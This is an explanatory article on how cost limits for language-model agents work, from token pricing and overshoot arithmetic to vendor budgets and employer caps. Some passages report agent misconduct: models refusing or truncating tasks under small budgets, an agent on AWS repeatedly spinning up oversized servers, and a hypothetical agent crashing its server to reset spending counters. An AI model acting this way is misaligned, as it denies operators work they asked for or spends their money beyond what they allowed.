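# Spending limits, token budgets and cost caps for deployed language-model agents

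## How agents spend money and where a limit can act

A language-model agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a file editor, a command line or a web search. Companies pay mostly by the amount of text the model reads and writes, which depends on how many steps the agent takes. That number is not fixed in advance, so operators set limits such as a budget for one task, a monthly cap for a whole organisation or a ceiling on requests per minute. How well a limit works depends on how the agent spends money and when the software checks the limit.

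Providers measure text in tokens; a token is roughly a short word or part of one. They charge one price for input tokens (the text sent to the model) and a higher price for output tokens (the text it produces). In December 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed its Claude Opus 5.5 model at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

The software around the model runs the agent loop. It sends the model the task and a description of the available tools. If the model's reply contains a request to run a tool, such as one that opens a file, the software runs it, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool request. *expensively quadratic*, a blog post from exe.dev, a company that builds a coding agent, shows the whole loop in about ten lines of code.

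### What a task costs

The bill for a task is a sum over all the calls in the loop:

cost = sum over calls of (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + tool charges

Tool charges are fees for using the tools themselves. Anthropic, for example, bills $10 per thousand web searches. It also counts the search results as input tokens, both in the turn when the search runs and in later turns.

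Repeated model calls affect an agent's cost more than any single price does, because the model keeps no memory between calls and the software usually resends the entire conversation each time. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens, of which the model writes 400 and a tool returns 1,600. The first call sends 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the twentieth 40,000. Twenty steps send 420,000 input tokens in total, and forty steps send 1,640,000. *Agentic Context Management* (Dadhich, 2026) gives the general formula. If each of n turns adds t tokens, the total is t × n(n+1)/2, which grows with the square of n.

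At hypothetical prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, excluding tool charges, 20 steps cost $2.10 for input and $0.20 for output. Forty steps cost $8.20 for input and $0.40 for output, so doubling the number of steps makes the total bill 3.7 times as large.

Prompt caching softens this. The provider stores the part of the conversation that it has already processed and charges much less to read it again. On most of its models Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for such a cache read, and on some of the newest a twentieth or a fortieth. Storing new text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the input price. With a read price of one tenth, the invented example comes out like this:

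| Steps | Input tokens sent | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 420,000 | $2.30 | $0.64 |
| 40 | 1,640,000 | $8.60 | $1.68 |
| 80 | 6,480,000 | $33.20 | $4.96 |
| 160 | 25,760,000 | $130.40 | $16.32 |

Caching saves a lot, but cost still grows faster than the number of steps. Going from 20 to 40 steps multiplies the cached bill by 2.6, and going from 80 to 160 multiplies it by 3.3, because by then cache reads make up most of it. exe.dev saw the same pattern in one of its own coding conversations, which cost $12.93. Cache reads accounted for half the cost by the time the conversation was 27,500 tokens long and for 87% at the end. exe.dev also points out that the cost of cache reads depends on the number of tokens times the number of calls, so an agent that does the same work in fewer calls costs less.

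Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a larger study, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, which ran eight models on 500 real software issues, four times each. Input tokens made up most of the cost, even with caching. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they examined most closely, cache reads were the largest cost in every phase of the work, although an output token costs fifty times as much as a cached one.

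The other remedy is to stop resending the full history. If the software caps the input to each call at a fixed number of tokens, total input grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Dadhich, who sells a service of this kind, calculates that with 500 new tokens per turn, resending the full history for 100 turns costs about six times as much as capping each call at 4,000 tokens. But shortening the history can remove something the agent needs later. Dadhich cites a case in which a summary cut 18,282 tokens to 122 and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%.

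None of this lets an operator work out a bill in advance. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, the most expensive of four runs on the same problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and the gap in tokens reached a factor of 30. A limit set just above the usual cost will therefore interrupt some ordinary work, while a limit high enough never to interrupt it leaves room for considerable waste.

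### The choices behind a limit

Anyone who sets a limit has to decide what the software counts, over what span, which component checks the count, and what happens when the count reaches the limit.

Software can count tokens, dollars, calls or time. Operators care about dollars, but counting them requires an accurate price list. Counting tokens doesn't, but a thousand output tokens and a thousand cached tokens cost very different amounts. Calls are the easiest to count but the poorest guide to cost, since in the example above, without caching, the first call costs two cents and the 160th costs $1.61. In *Token Budgets*, a catalogue of 63 confirmed budget overruns with a proposed remedy, Khan (2026) tested the step limits of three agent frameworks against a dollar cap of about half a cent. With the most verbose provider, spending reached up to 1,395% of the cap.

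A spending limit can cover a single call, a task, a session, a day or a month. Limits over short spans catch faults early. Longer ones are also needed because a thousand tasks that each stay under a $5 cap can still cost nearly $5,000 in total. AWS's design guidance *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends combining limits per cycle of the agent's loop, per task and per day.

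The weakest way to enforce a limit is to leave it to the model. An advisory budget asks the model to stay within a stated limit, but nothing stops the agent if it goes over. A hard cap is enforced by software outside the model, which refuses or pauses further work. That software may be the program that runs the agent's loop, a gateway (a server that model requests pass through and that can count, price and block them), or the provider's billing system. AWS advises placing the control outside the agent's loop, because text that manipulates the agent could otherwise make it exceed its budget. An advisory budget is still useful because an agent that has the figure may finish its work cleanly, whereas a hard cap can cut it off halfway through an edit. Anthropic offers both kinds.

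The last choice is between an alert, a pause and a refusal, and an operator can't tell which one applies from the word "limit" on a settings page. Willison (2024) welcomed a new OpenAI feature that rejected requests once a project had passed its monthly cap, and thought it finally made public demos safe from accidental bankruptcy. A later reply in *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, described the monthly budget as a soft threshold that did not stop requests. By August 2026 OpenAI offered both a spend alert and a hard limit. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, the alert sends a notification while traffic continues, and the hard limit, which the customer has to switch on, makes requests fail.

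### How far spending can pass a limit

Even a hard cap may allow some spending after the count reaches the limit. The size of this overshoot depends on when the check happens.

Let B be the limit and c the most that any one call can cost. The software adds up the cost of finished calls and starts another only while the total is below B. The last call starts with the total below B and adds at most c, so spending ends below B + c. *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (2026), a paper on choosing models for a stream of tasks under a fixed budget, uses this rule. It allows a call whenever any money is left, even if the call costs more than the remainder, and stops service after the call that reaches or crosses the budget. Khan found the same behaviour in two kinds of cost control already in use, a callback that totals spending inside the agent's program and the budget feature of LiteLLM, a gateway.

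Agents often run several calls at once, for instance when one agent hands parts of a job to sub-agents. Suppose a new call can start only while finished calls total less than the limit B, at most n calls run at once, and each call costs at most c. When the last call starts, up to n − 1 others may still be running, and their cost is not yet counted. Total spending can therefore approach B + n × c. With a limit of $10, calls of up to $0.80 and 25 sub-agents each running one call at a time, that is almost $30.

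A finished call whose cost has not yet been added to the counter has the same effect as a call in flight. OpenAI warns that its hard limit does not act instantly and that recorded spending can slightly exceed it. The other quantity, c, is also larger than it appears at the start of a task, because agents tend to reach the limit late, when the history is long and each call costs the most.

An operator who must not exceed a budget can refuse new calls before spending reaches it. If calls run one at a time and each costs at most $0.80, refusing new calls once the total reaches $9.20 keeps spending under $10. With 25 calls running at once, the margin would have to be $20, which is twice the budget.

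Reservation prevents the overshoot by setting aside the most a call could cost before the call is made. The software counts the input tokens, takes the maximum output length it will allow, and prices both. At the invented prices, a call with 100,000 input tokens and at most 8,000 output tokens could cost $0.70. The software reserves that sum if it fits in the remaining budget and refuses the call otherwise. If the reply is only 400 tokens long, the call costs $0.51 and the other $0.19 returns to the budget. Actual costs plus outstanding reservations never exceed B, so spending stays at or below B however many calls are in flight, provided that no call costs more than its reservation.

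The software has to check the remaining budget and reserve money for a call in one operation. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a runtime system that hosts agents, distinguishes a reservation from a preflight check, which rejects a call that would exceed the budget but sets aside no money for a call it allows. With $1 left, two simultaneous calls of up to $0.80 each would both pass a preflight check and could spend a total of $1.60. Reserving $0.80 for one call leaves $0.20, so the software refuses the other. If a call is interrupted and its usage can't be determined, *Agent libOS* charges the full reservation.

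According to Khan, a reserved budget holds if the estimate of input tokens is at least as high as the number the provider bills. The provider must also respect the maximum output length, report usage no lower than what it bills, and keep its prices unchanged during the session. These conditions depend on the provider, so the operator's code cannot guarantee them. Khan excludes reasoning models, which produce hidden text before they answer, because providers bill for hidden tokens that the output maximum does not limit.

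A safe estimate also ties up money. Khan's default estimator sets aside four to six times the actual cost, so 1,000 sessions a day at $0.50 each would hold about $3,000 in reservations against $500 in actual spending. Near the end of a budget, software of this kind refuses calls that would have fit. Counting tokens exactly before each call brings the reservation close to the actual cost but adds roughly one to two seconds of delay per call.

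Both bounds apply only to spending that passes through the check. If a tool calls a second model with a separate key, a gateway that handles only the main agent's calls won't count that spending, so it can report that the agent is within budget even when the total is over the limit.

### Rate limits and slow loops

A rate limit caps requests or tokens per unit of time, and a spending limit caps the total spent. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes both. In December 2026, an organisation on the lowest standard tier could send Claude Opus 5.5 up to 2 million input tokens and receive up to 400,000 output tokens a minute, which would cost $16 at list prices. The tier also had a monthly spending cap of $500, which an agent running at that rate would reach in about half an hour. Without the cap, thirty days at that rate would cost about $691,000.

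A loop can be expensive without ever reaching a rate limit. An agent with 100,000 tokens of history might keep requesting a tool that fails every time, with the software calling the model again every thirty seconds. That makes two requests and 200,000 input tokens a minute, well under Anthropic's limits of 4,000 requests and 2 million input tokens. At the invented input price, each attempt costs $0.50, so the loop spends $60 an hour, or $3,600 between 8 p.m. on Friday and 8 a.m. on Monday. Khan describes the same pattern in real deployments, where retries at a few cents each added up to thousands of dollars before anyone noticed.

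Caching cuts this bill to about $360 but makes the loop even harder to detect, because Anthropic charges for cache reads without counting them towards the limit on input tokens. Lowering the rate limit would not help much either, because a limit tight enough to stop two calls a minute would also stop nearly all useful work. A spending cap on the task does stop the loop. With $20 left under the cap, the loop ends after 40 attempts, or twenty minutes.

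Rate limits are still useful alongside a spending cap. AWS assigns them to sustained heavy use, which an operator would rather slow down than stop, and leaves single runaway sessions to cutoffs. Rate limits also restrict how far an agent can exceed its cap when the billing system records calls late. With a ten-minute delay, an agent spending the full $16 a minute can overshoot by about $160, plus the cost of any cache reads.

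## Limits on a single task: Anthropic's advisory budgets and enforced session caps

Anthropic offers three limits on a single task or part of one. The max_tokens setting caps the length of a single response. A task budget gives the model a token allowance for the whole agent loop and relies on it to stay within that allowance. A session budget caps the dollar cost of everything an agent does in one session, and Anthropic's servers enforce it.

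| Limit | What it counts | Span | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| max_tokens | Tokens the model generates | One response | The response breaks off |
| Task budget | Tokens the model generates, plus tool results | All the calls that follow one user message | The model should wrap up, but nothing stops it |
| Session budget | Dollars at list price | One session, including its sub-agents | The session pauses and can resume later |

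### A cap on each response

A response stops when it reaches max_tokens, even in the middle of a tool request. Claude Opus 5.5 can write up to 128,000 tokens in one response, so the output of each response costs at most $2.56 at list price. Reserving budget before a call requires a worst-case price for that call, and max_tokens determines the output part of it. The setting does not limit the cost of a task, because the agent loop can make any number of calls.

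Setting it very low also causes trouble, because the model's reasoning, which Anthropic calls thinking, draws on the same allowance as the rest of the response. Anthropic's *Task budgets* recommends at least 64,000 tokens at the two highest settings of effort, which controls how thoroughly the model reasons at each step.

### A countdown for the whole loop

Task budgets are a beta feature. They worked with four Claude models in June 2026 and with twelve by the end of November. The developer sends a token total with the request, and Anthropic's servers insert a marker into the conversation that shows how many tokens remain, because agents can misjudge this. The servers update the marker as the model thinks, requests tools, reads their results and writes text.

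Anthropic illustrates the counting with a task that takes three requests. A developer sets a budget of 100,000 tokens and asks Claude to audit a code repository for security problems, with a command line as its only tool. In the first request, the model thinks, then calls the tool to check the project's dependencies for known vulnerabilities. The thinking and the tool call use 5,000 tokens, leaving 95,000.

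The developer's software runs the command, gets 2,800 tokens of output and sends back the whole conversation, about 7,800 tokens. Only the 2,800 new tokens count against the budget. The model generates another 4,000 tokens, asking to search the source code, and 88,200 remain. The third request carries about 13,000 tokens, of which 1,200 are new. The model writes a 6,000-token report and finishes with 81,000 tokens left. Over the three requests, the software has sent about 20,820 tokens and the budget has fallen by 19,000.

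The tokens sent and the tokens counted are almost equal in such a short task, but they diverge in a longer one, so a task budget limits how much work the agent does but not what that work costs. The invented agent described earlier adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation at each step. Over 40 steps the countdown falls by about 80,000 tokens, while the software sends 1.64 million. Over 160 steps the countdown falls by about 320,000, four times as much, but the bill with caching rises from $1.68 to $16.32, nearly ten times as much.

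The budget covers one turn, which Anthropic defines as everything the model does in response to a user message that contains no tool results. The next such message starts a new turn with a new budget, even if it contains only the word "Continue." Software that sends this message whenever the agent stops would keep renewing the budget. For now, the renewal is only partial, because the countdown still includes text from earlier turns that remains in the conversation.

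### Keeping the count when the conversation shrinks

Long tasks often need compaction, in which software replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. If Anthropic's servers do this during a turn, tokens from before the summary still count against the budget. If the developer's own software does it, the servers have no record of how many tokens the deleted text used, and the countdown would return to the full total.

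The developer can prevent this by sending a second number, called `remaining`. In Anthropic's example, the total is 128,000 tokens and the agent has used 45,000 before the compaction, so the software sends 83,000. It should then send that same number with every later request, because the servers already count everything still in the conversation.

A developer who lowers the budget at every request while also resending the full history makes the servers count the same tokens twice. In the security audit, the software would send 95,000 with the second request and 88,200 with the third. The servers would subtract the whole history from those figures again, and the model's countdown would end near 69,000 instead of the correct 81,000. On a longer task the error grows, and the model wraps up well before it needs to. Each new value also prevents the provider from reusing the cached conversation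 that contains the old one, which raises the developer's bill.

This mistake is hard to notice because only the model gets the countdown. According to Anthropic's June 2026 documentation, the response sent to the developer has no field for the remaining budget. To work it out, developers have to add up the generated tokens and tool results themselves.

### What the budget does not stop

Anthropic describes a task budget as a soft hint and warns that Claude might occasionally exceed it to finish an action when stopping halfway would do more harm. Anthropic advises developers who want a hard cap on cost to combine the budget with a reasonable max_tokens value.

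That combination limits the length of each response but not the number of responses. One of Anthropic's code samples sets a task budget of 64,000 tokens and max_tokens to 128,000, so a single response could use twice the budget for the whole task. If the model did not stop when the countdown ran out, the loop could continue indefinitely. A developer can prevent this by also limiting the number of calls in the software that runs the loop. With at most 40 calls of at most 8,000 output tokens each, Claude Opus 5.5 can generate no more than 320,000 output tokens, which cost $6.40. The developer still has to limit input separately.

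### Budgets too small for the task

Anthropic's servers return an error for any task budget below 20,000 tokens. This minimum is very small for an agent, since even the three-request audit uses close to 20,000 tokens.

A budget above the minimum can still be far too small for the task. Anthropic's June documentation warned that such a budget, for example 20,000 tokens for a several-hour coding task, could cause "refusal-like behavior". The model may decline to start, cut the task down drastically, or stop early with a partial result. Anthropic advised developers who saw unexpected refusals to raise the budget before investigating other settings.

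The warning gives no measurement of how often this happens. An agent that declines a task spends very little, so anyone who judges a budget by the bill alone would count the refusal as a success. A developer who doesn't know about the effect might also blame the model's safety training or ability. Checking whether the agent completed the work, as well as what it spent, would expose both errors.

The budget can also affect a task that the model finishes. Thinking counts against the budget, and the model thinks less as the countdown falls. The last steps of a long task, which may include checking the result, therefore get the least reasoning.

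Anthropic recommends choosing a budget by running a representative set of tasks without one and recording how many tokens each uses. It suggests starting near the 99th percentile, where the budget affects few ordinary tasks, and then testing higher and lower values.

### A dollar cap that pauses the agent

Anthropic added session budgets on 7 August 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. They apply to Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the agent loop on its own servers. Anthropic starts every model call in this service, so it can decline to start the next one.

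In *Budgets*, a walkthrough in Anthropic's collection of code examples, Avilla (2026) ran an agent with a $0.10 cap. The agent had to write a brief on companies that sell system-monitoring software. It could search the web and fetch pages, and it was told to keep researching until it was confident that the brief was complete. It made eleven tool calls in about fourteen seconds, and the session paused at $0.12, before the agent had written anything to the user.

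Avilla then tried to lower the cap to $0.01, but the server rejected the change because the session had already spent more than that. He raised it to $5.00, and the agent resumed where it had stopped, without a new message. It ran dozens more searches, fetched pages, wrote the brief and finished at $1.83. The original cap was about a twentieth of what the task needed, but the files, conversation and tool state were all preserved during the pause.

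The price of that run suggests that the cap counts more than model tokens. Avilla wrote that the cap covered only token costs, but a September 2026 version of Anthropic's *Session budgets* also includes web searches and running time, the latter at $0.08 an hour. Avilla's code uses Claude Sonnet 5 by default, and at that model's list prices the 471 input tokens and 606 output tokens he reported would cost less than one cent. Ten searches at a cent each cost exactly $0.10. Cached text, which those token counts probably leave out, could explain some or all of the rest of the price, but searches are the simpler explanation.

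Anthropic counts spending towards the cap at public list prices, even for organisations with negotiated discounts. With a 20% discount, a session that pauses at $10 has cost the organisation $8. The server rejects any capped session that includes a model without a list price, because the total would be meaningless.

### How far a session can pass its cap

The server compares the total with the cap before each model request, and a request that has already started runs to completion. Anthropic says the overshoot is at most one model request per thread, where a thread is the main agent or one of its sub-agents. In its example, a session with a cap of 50 cents pauses at 53. The two-cent overshoot in Avilla's run was 20% of a very small cap, but would be only 0.4% of a $5.00 cap.

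Tool charges may widen that margin. In Avilla's log, the ten searches appear after a script that begins with a list of search queries, which suggests that the model launched all ten with one request. If so, no check took place between the first search and the last. A script that ran 500 searches would add $5 before the next check, whatever the model request itself cost.

All the threads in a session draw on one budget, and the server prices each thread at the rate of the model it uses. Splitting a job among 25 sub-agents therefore doesn't multiply the allowance. But Anthropic provides no caps for individual threads, so a single sub-agent stuck in a loop can use up the shared budget. When the budget runs out, each thread pauses at its next request.

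### Raising, removing and attaching the cap

A paused session accepts only messages that settle work already under way, such as the result of a tool the agent had called. The server records the result without calling the model again. To continue the session, the developer must raise or remove the cap. A new cap must exceed what the session has already spent, which is usually slightly more than the old cap.

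The developer can automate this decision. Anthropic can notify another program when a session reaches its cap, and that program can raise the cap or leave the session paused. If the program always raises the cap, spending depends on the program's rule instead of the original cap.

A developer can attach a cap only when creating the session and cannot restore it after removing it. Neither Avilla nor Anthropic gives a technical reason. One possible reason is that the server checks at creation whether every model the agent might use has a list price. A developer who is unsure can start with a very high cap and lower it later, as long as it stays above the amount already spent.

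The cap also applies to each session separately. Developers can set a budget on a deployment, which is a stored configuration that starts sessions, for instance on a schedule. The server copies that budget to every session the deployment starts, so it does not limit the deployment's total spending.

Anthropic's two budgets can't be used together because task budgets are unavailable on Managed Agents. An agent in a capped session gets no official countdown, so it can reach the cap partway through its work unless the developer warns it some other way. The session pauses at the cap, which is less harmful than a cutoff if someone is there to raise the cap.

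### Docker's counters restart from zero

Docker makes a program that runs agents on a developer's own machine or server. Docker's *Budget* describes limits on money, tokens and working time, which can be used separately or together. Spending has no limit unless the configuration file includes a budget.

Like Anthropic, Docker makes sub-agents share one budget. It explains that a run could otherwise spend the cap many times over by creating more sub-agents. Developers can also define separate named budgets, such as one for research and another for running commands, and assign agents to them. This lets developers limit individual agents, which Anthropic's session budgets don't allow.

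The program checks spending between turns, so a run can exceed its limit by the cost of the turn in progress. In Docker's example, a run with a $0.0300 limit stops at $0.0312. The stop is final, so a developer who wants the agent to continue has to edit the configuration file, whereas Anthropic resumes the session as soon as the developer raises the cap.

Docker keeps its counters in the computer's memory. They persist between messages but reset to zero when the server restarts, even if the agent resumes a saved conversation whose earlier cost is on record. If an agent with a $5 limit crashed its server each time it had spent $4, and another program restarted the server automatically, the agent could spend $40 over ten crashes without reaching the limit. Saving the total to disk with the conversation would prevent this.

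A second problem is that a model adds nothing to Docker's dollar total if Docker has no price for it, as can happen with a model on a company's private server. Docker displays a warning and lets the run continue. Anthropic refuses to create such a session, which is safer but prevents the work. Docker users can still limit such a model by entering a price by hand or setting a token limit, which doesn't depend on prices.

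### Per-task limits in OpenAI's and Google's agents

OpenAI's coding agent Codex has two limits of this kind. The first applies to Goals, a feature that keeps the agent working towards a stated result over many turns. According to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, Codex starts another turn only while the goal is active and within its budget. When the budget runs out, the agent should stop substantive work, summarise its progress and any obstacles, and identify the next useful step. OpenAI stresses that reaching the budget does not mean the goal is complete.

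Goals combine a software check with instructions to the model. The model can mark a goal complete, but only the user or the system can mark it as limited by its budget. When the feature appeared in April 2026, Willison observed that OpenAI seemed to have built it mainly from prompts, including one for when the budget runs out. If so, the software can refuse to start another turn, but ending the current one cleanly depends on the model following that prompt.

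The second limit covers a rollout, meaning one run of Codex with all its agent threads. rka-oai (2026), in *[codex] add rollout token budget configuration (1/N)*, a change to Codex's source code from June 2026, adds settings for a token limit, a reminder interval, and separate weights for the tokens the model reads and writes. The sample configuration sets a limit of 100,000 tokens with a reminder every 10,000, and counts a token the model reads as a tenth of one it writes. Vaughan (2026), in *Rollout Token Budgets*, an independent guide to the feature, reports that Codex stops turns once the total reaches the limit. Codex thus combines advance warnings to the agent with a limit enforced by software, which Anthropic keeps separate.

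Google's *Antigravity agent* describes a hosted agent that can run code, manage files and browse the web. An optional setting, max_total_tokens, sets the "Max total tokens for the agent run." A suitable value is hard to choose because a single interaction typically uses between 100,000 and 3 million tokens, by Google's estimate. A cap of 1 million would interrupt some normal work and still let a small task use ten times what it needed. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's guide to the service, lists "budget_exceeded" as a possible interaction status, separate from "completed", so a calling program can tell the two outcomes apart.

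### What a limit of 100,000 tokens allows

Products that state their limits in tokens count them differently. Docker counts everything the model reads and writes on every call, including cached text. Codex's sample settings count each token the model reads as a tenth of a token. Anthropic's task budget counts each piece of text once.

The invented agent from earlier, which adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation at each step, would reach 100,000 tokens at very different points. The costs below use the same hypothetical prices with caching. The Codex row is based on the assumption that Codex's weight for reading applies to all the input in each call.

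| Limit of 100,000 tokens | Steps before the limit | Cost by then |
|---|---|---|
| Docker | 10 | $0.27 |
| Codex, sample settings | 30 | $1.11 |
| Anthropic task budget | about 50 | about $2.35 |

The same number permits nearly nine times as much spending under Anthropic's rule as under Docker's, and Anthropic's is the only one of the three that software does not enforce. A developer who moves an agent from one product to another therefore has to measure its use again before setting a limit.

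## Spending limits for a whole organisation, and bills that exceeded them

Session caps don't limit how many sessions a company's staff and software start, so to limit total spending, a company needs a count that covers many agents, employees and applications. It can rely on its provider's count or keep its own by sending model requests through a gateway. Some employers also set an allowance for each employee. Several large bills in 2026 came from spending that no such limit covered.

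### How a gateway counts and refuses

The network and security company Cloudflare added dollar limits to its AI Gateway on 5 June 2026. Cloudflare (2026) reported that many of its customers gave all their engineers one API key, the secret code that identifies which account a model provider should bill. These customers could not tell from the monthly invoice who had spent the money.

To set a limit, an administrator chooses a dollar amount, a daily, weekly or monthly window, and the requests that count towards it. According to Cloudflare's documentation, the gateway checks every applicable limit before it forwards a request. If any limit has been reached, the gateway refuses the request, and continues to refuse such requests until the window resets. After the provider answers, the gateway calculates the cost from the token counts and the model's price, then adds it to the running totals.

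A limit can apply to one shared total or to separate totals for each user, team or agent. The gateway identifies them by labels attached to the requests. If a company limits each of its 100 agents to $50 a day, together they could still spend $5,000 a day. The company can add a shared limit of $1,000 a day, and the gateway will then refuse a request if either the agent or the whole group has reached its limit.

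Because the gateway records the cost only after a request finishes, a burst of simultaneous requests can briefly exceed the limit, according to Cloudflare's documentation. With a $500 limit and $499.90 already recorded, 50 simultaneous requests costing $0.40 each would all get through and bring spending to $519.90, about 4% over the limit. With a $10 limit and $9.90 recorded, the same burst would bring spending to $29.90, almost three times the limit. A small budget for an agent that makes many calls at once is therefore much less exact than a large budget for a department. Requests that arrive before the total catches up also get through, and the documentation gives no maximum for that delay.

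A fixed daily window resets at midnight, so an agent limited to $100 a day could spend $100 just before midnight and another $100 just after. A rolling window prevents this by always counting the previous 24 hours. Cloudflare offers both types of window.

Separate totals also depend on accurate labels. Cloudflare acknowledges that the gateway accepts whatever label an application sends. A program that invents a new agent name for every run gets a new budget each time. Cloudflare's remedy is to combine the gateway with its login service, which attaches a verified identity to each request.

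When a spending limit is reached, the gateway returns error code 429, which many services also use for rate limits. Software that mistakes the error for a temporary rate limit may keep retrying for the rest of the month. The retries incur no model fees, but the work has stopped and the program may not report why. Microsoft's Azure gateway returns 429 for a rate limit and 403 for an exhausted quota, so a program can tell them apart.

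Cloudflare's customers can also switch to a cheaper model when they reach a spending limit, instead of refusing requests. People can keep working, but total spending is no longer capped unless the administrator also limits spending on the cheaper model.

Cloudflare estimates costs on what it calls a "best-effort" basis and refers customers to the model provider's figures for exact amounts. Its spending limits apply only to models with known prices. Microsoft's gateway counts tokens instead of cost, and each gateway a company runs keeps a separate count. If a company sends a team's requests through three gateways, each with a quota of 10 million tokens, the team can use 30 million.

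Microsoft distinguishes these quotas from financial budgets, which use billing data and can send alerts or start an automated response. It compares a budget alert to a smoke detector and says an agent also needs a circuit breaker.

### A month's budget can go on one run

In an August 2026 post about a cost-control system called TokenOps, Microsoft argued for limiting each run, meaning one task from the first model call to the last. According to the post, a monthly limit applies only to the total, so a run that retries a failed step hundreds of times may finish before the limit takes effect.

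The post overstates the case against monthly limits in general. Alerts based on billing data do arrive late, but a gateway checks the limit before every request, and the post's own comparison lists Cloudflare's gateway among those that can stop spending this way. The better objection is that a monthly limit is far too large for one run. If a team has $5,000 a month and an agent gets stuck on the second day, the agent can spend almost all of it before the gateway stops it. The gateway will then also refuse requests from everyone else on the team for the next four weeks.

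TokenOps gives each run an identifier and counts all of its calls, including those by sub-agents, in one shared record. In an early version, each program kept its own total. When two agents in separate programs worked on one run with a $2 cap, the run could have spent $4 while both programs reported that it was within budget. Microsoft says this version passed every test.

The finished system checks spending before each call. At about 80% of the budget, it switches to a cheaper model, shortens the prompt or instructs the agent to answer with what it has. If the largest possible cost of the next call would exceed the remaining budget, it lowers the limit on reply length or stops the run. By default, each program reads a local copy of the total and updates the shared record after the call, so several programs together can still exceed the budget. A strict check avoids this but requires a network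 request before every call.

Microsoft tested TokenOps on 27 trials with two agent frameworks. The average cost of a run fell from $0.068 to $0.014, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. This is weak evidence that limits per run work better than monthly limits, because Microsoft compared TokenOps only with runs that had no spending control. The runs were also few and very cheap. Microsoft says that a cost cap cannot distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one, so a run that finished within the cap may still have given a wrong answer.

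Cloudflare's labels can partly serve the same purpose. If an application labels every request with its run's identifier, the gateway can keep a separate total for each run. The application would have to pass the label on to every sub-agent, and the company would have to choose a window longer than the longest run, or the budget would renew partway through. The company would still need a separate monthly limit to restrict the number of runs.

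### What employers allow their staff

Uber is the best-documented case of an employer that overspent and then introduced a cap. It had encouraged staff to use AI coding tools and ranked teams by usage on an internal leaderboard. Angelo (2026) reported in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* that the company had spent its whole budget for these tools by about the end of April. At that average rate, the full year would have cost three times the budget. Uber's chief technology officer told The Information that the company was "back to the drawing board", according to Outlook Business' *Uber Caps AI Tool Usage After Exhausting Yearly Budget*.

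Uber limits each employee to $1,500 a month on each AI coding tool. A spokesperson confirmed the cap to Bloomberg for *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026), so it is better sourced than most figures of this kind. Each tool has a separate allowance, so someone who uses two can spend $3,000 a month, and the cap doesn't cover other kinds of AI software. The American Bazaar reports that employees can exceed the cap with permission.

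In November 2026, Gurman reported in Bloomberg's *Apple lowers internal AI usage budgets in move to reduce spending* that Apple had cut the daily AI usage cap for some engineers from $300 to $200 the month before. It planned to go as low as $100 for some engineering teams. Many groups outside engineering already had a $100 cap, and Apple had considered $25 for some of them. Staff who need more can ask senior leaders for an exemption. The figures come from unnamed sources, and Apple declined to comment. Later accounts made the limits sound stricter. Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping*, for instance, described a hard cap of $200 on Apple's engineers without saying that it applied only to some of them.

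Digiday also interviewed advertising agencies. PMG, an American media agency, limits each employee to $50 a day in its internal AI portal. Roast has had individual caps since March and raises them at busy times. Dept sets its caps by team. At Brainlabs, an employee who reaches the limit shows the work to the head of department, who can approve a higher limit.

These limits cover different periods, so the table converts them to a month of 21 working days for someone who spends the full allowance.

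| Employer and group | Stated cap | Most that one person could spend in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, some engineers | $200 a day | $4,200 |
| Apple, many groups outside engineering | $100 a day | $2,100 |
| Uber, all employees | $1,500 a month per coding tool | $1,500 per tool |
| PMG, staff using its portal | $50 a day | $1,050 |
| Tesla, employees | $200 a week | $840 |

The Tesla figure also comes from Gurman. None of these caps limits the company's total spending. If a thousand people each reached Uber's limit on two tools, the bill would be $3 million a month. Caps per person stop a few employees, or their agents, from running up extreme bills, but a company that wants to protect an annual budget still needs a shared limit.

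The main argument for caps is that staff have little reason to economise without them. Cloudflare observes that people without a budget will choose the most powerful model for every task, even simple ones. Roast's head of innovation told Digiday that the cap had made staff think about what they used tokens for, and that some had stopped using AI for repetitive jobs that ordinary software could do. PMG talks to employees who reach the cap more than once, and may then give them a larger budget or advice about cheaper models.

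Willison (2026) thought Uber's cap was a rational response to its overspending. The overspending had not surprised him, because Uber would have set its budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. He calculated that if an engineer reached the cap on two tools, their usage would cost about 11% of median engineer pay. Whether that is worth paying depends on what the engineer produces, and Uber's chief operating officer said he could not yet connect the rise in usage to more useful features for customers.

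Caps may discourage people from learning what the tools can do. Digiday reports the view that agencies should experiment now, while providers keep prices low. A cap can also save very little. Some Apple employees told Bloomberg that few colleagues had used the full $300. If so, a cut to $200 affects only the heaviest users, and Apple may exempt them if their work requires it.

According to Fortune (2026), a consultant told Axios that a client had spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to cap its employees' AI use. The consultant didn't name the client, so the figure is hard to check and gives little idea of what an ordinary company risks.

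### A cloud bill that no token budget counted

DN42 is a hobbyist network where volunteers practise running internet infrastructure, mostly on small rented servers. In May 2026 someone gave an agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline for scanning the network. Lan Tian (2026) described the episode from inside the DN42 community in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*.

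According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, the agent chose five large servers with 48 processors each, along with load balancers and other services. It then applied its setup template repeatedly, which created all of them again. A day later, AWS charged the operator's card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894, or 29% of the original. Members of the community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

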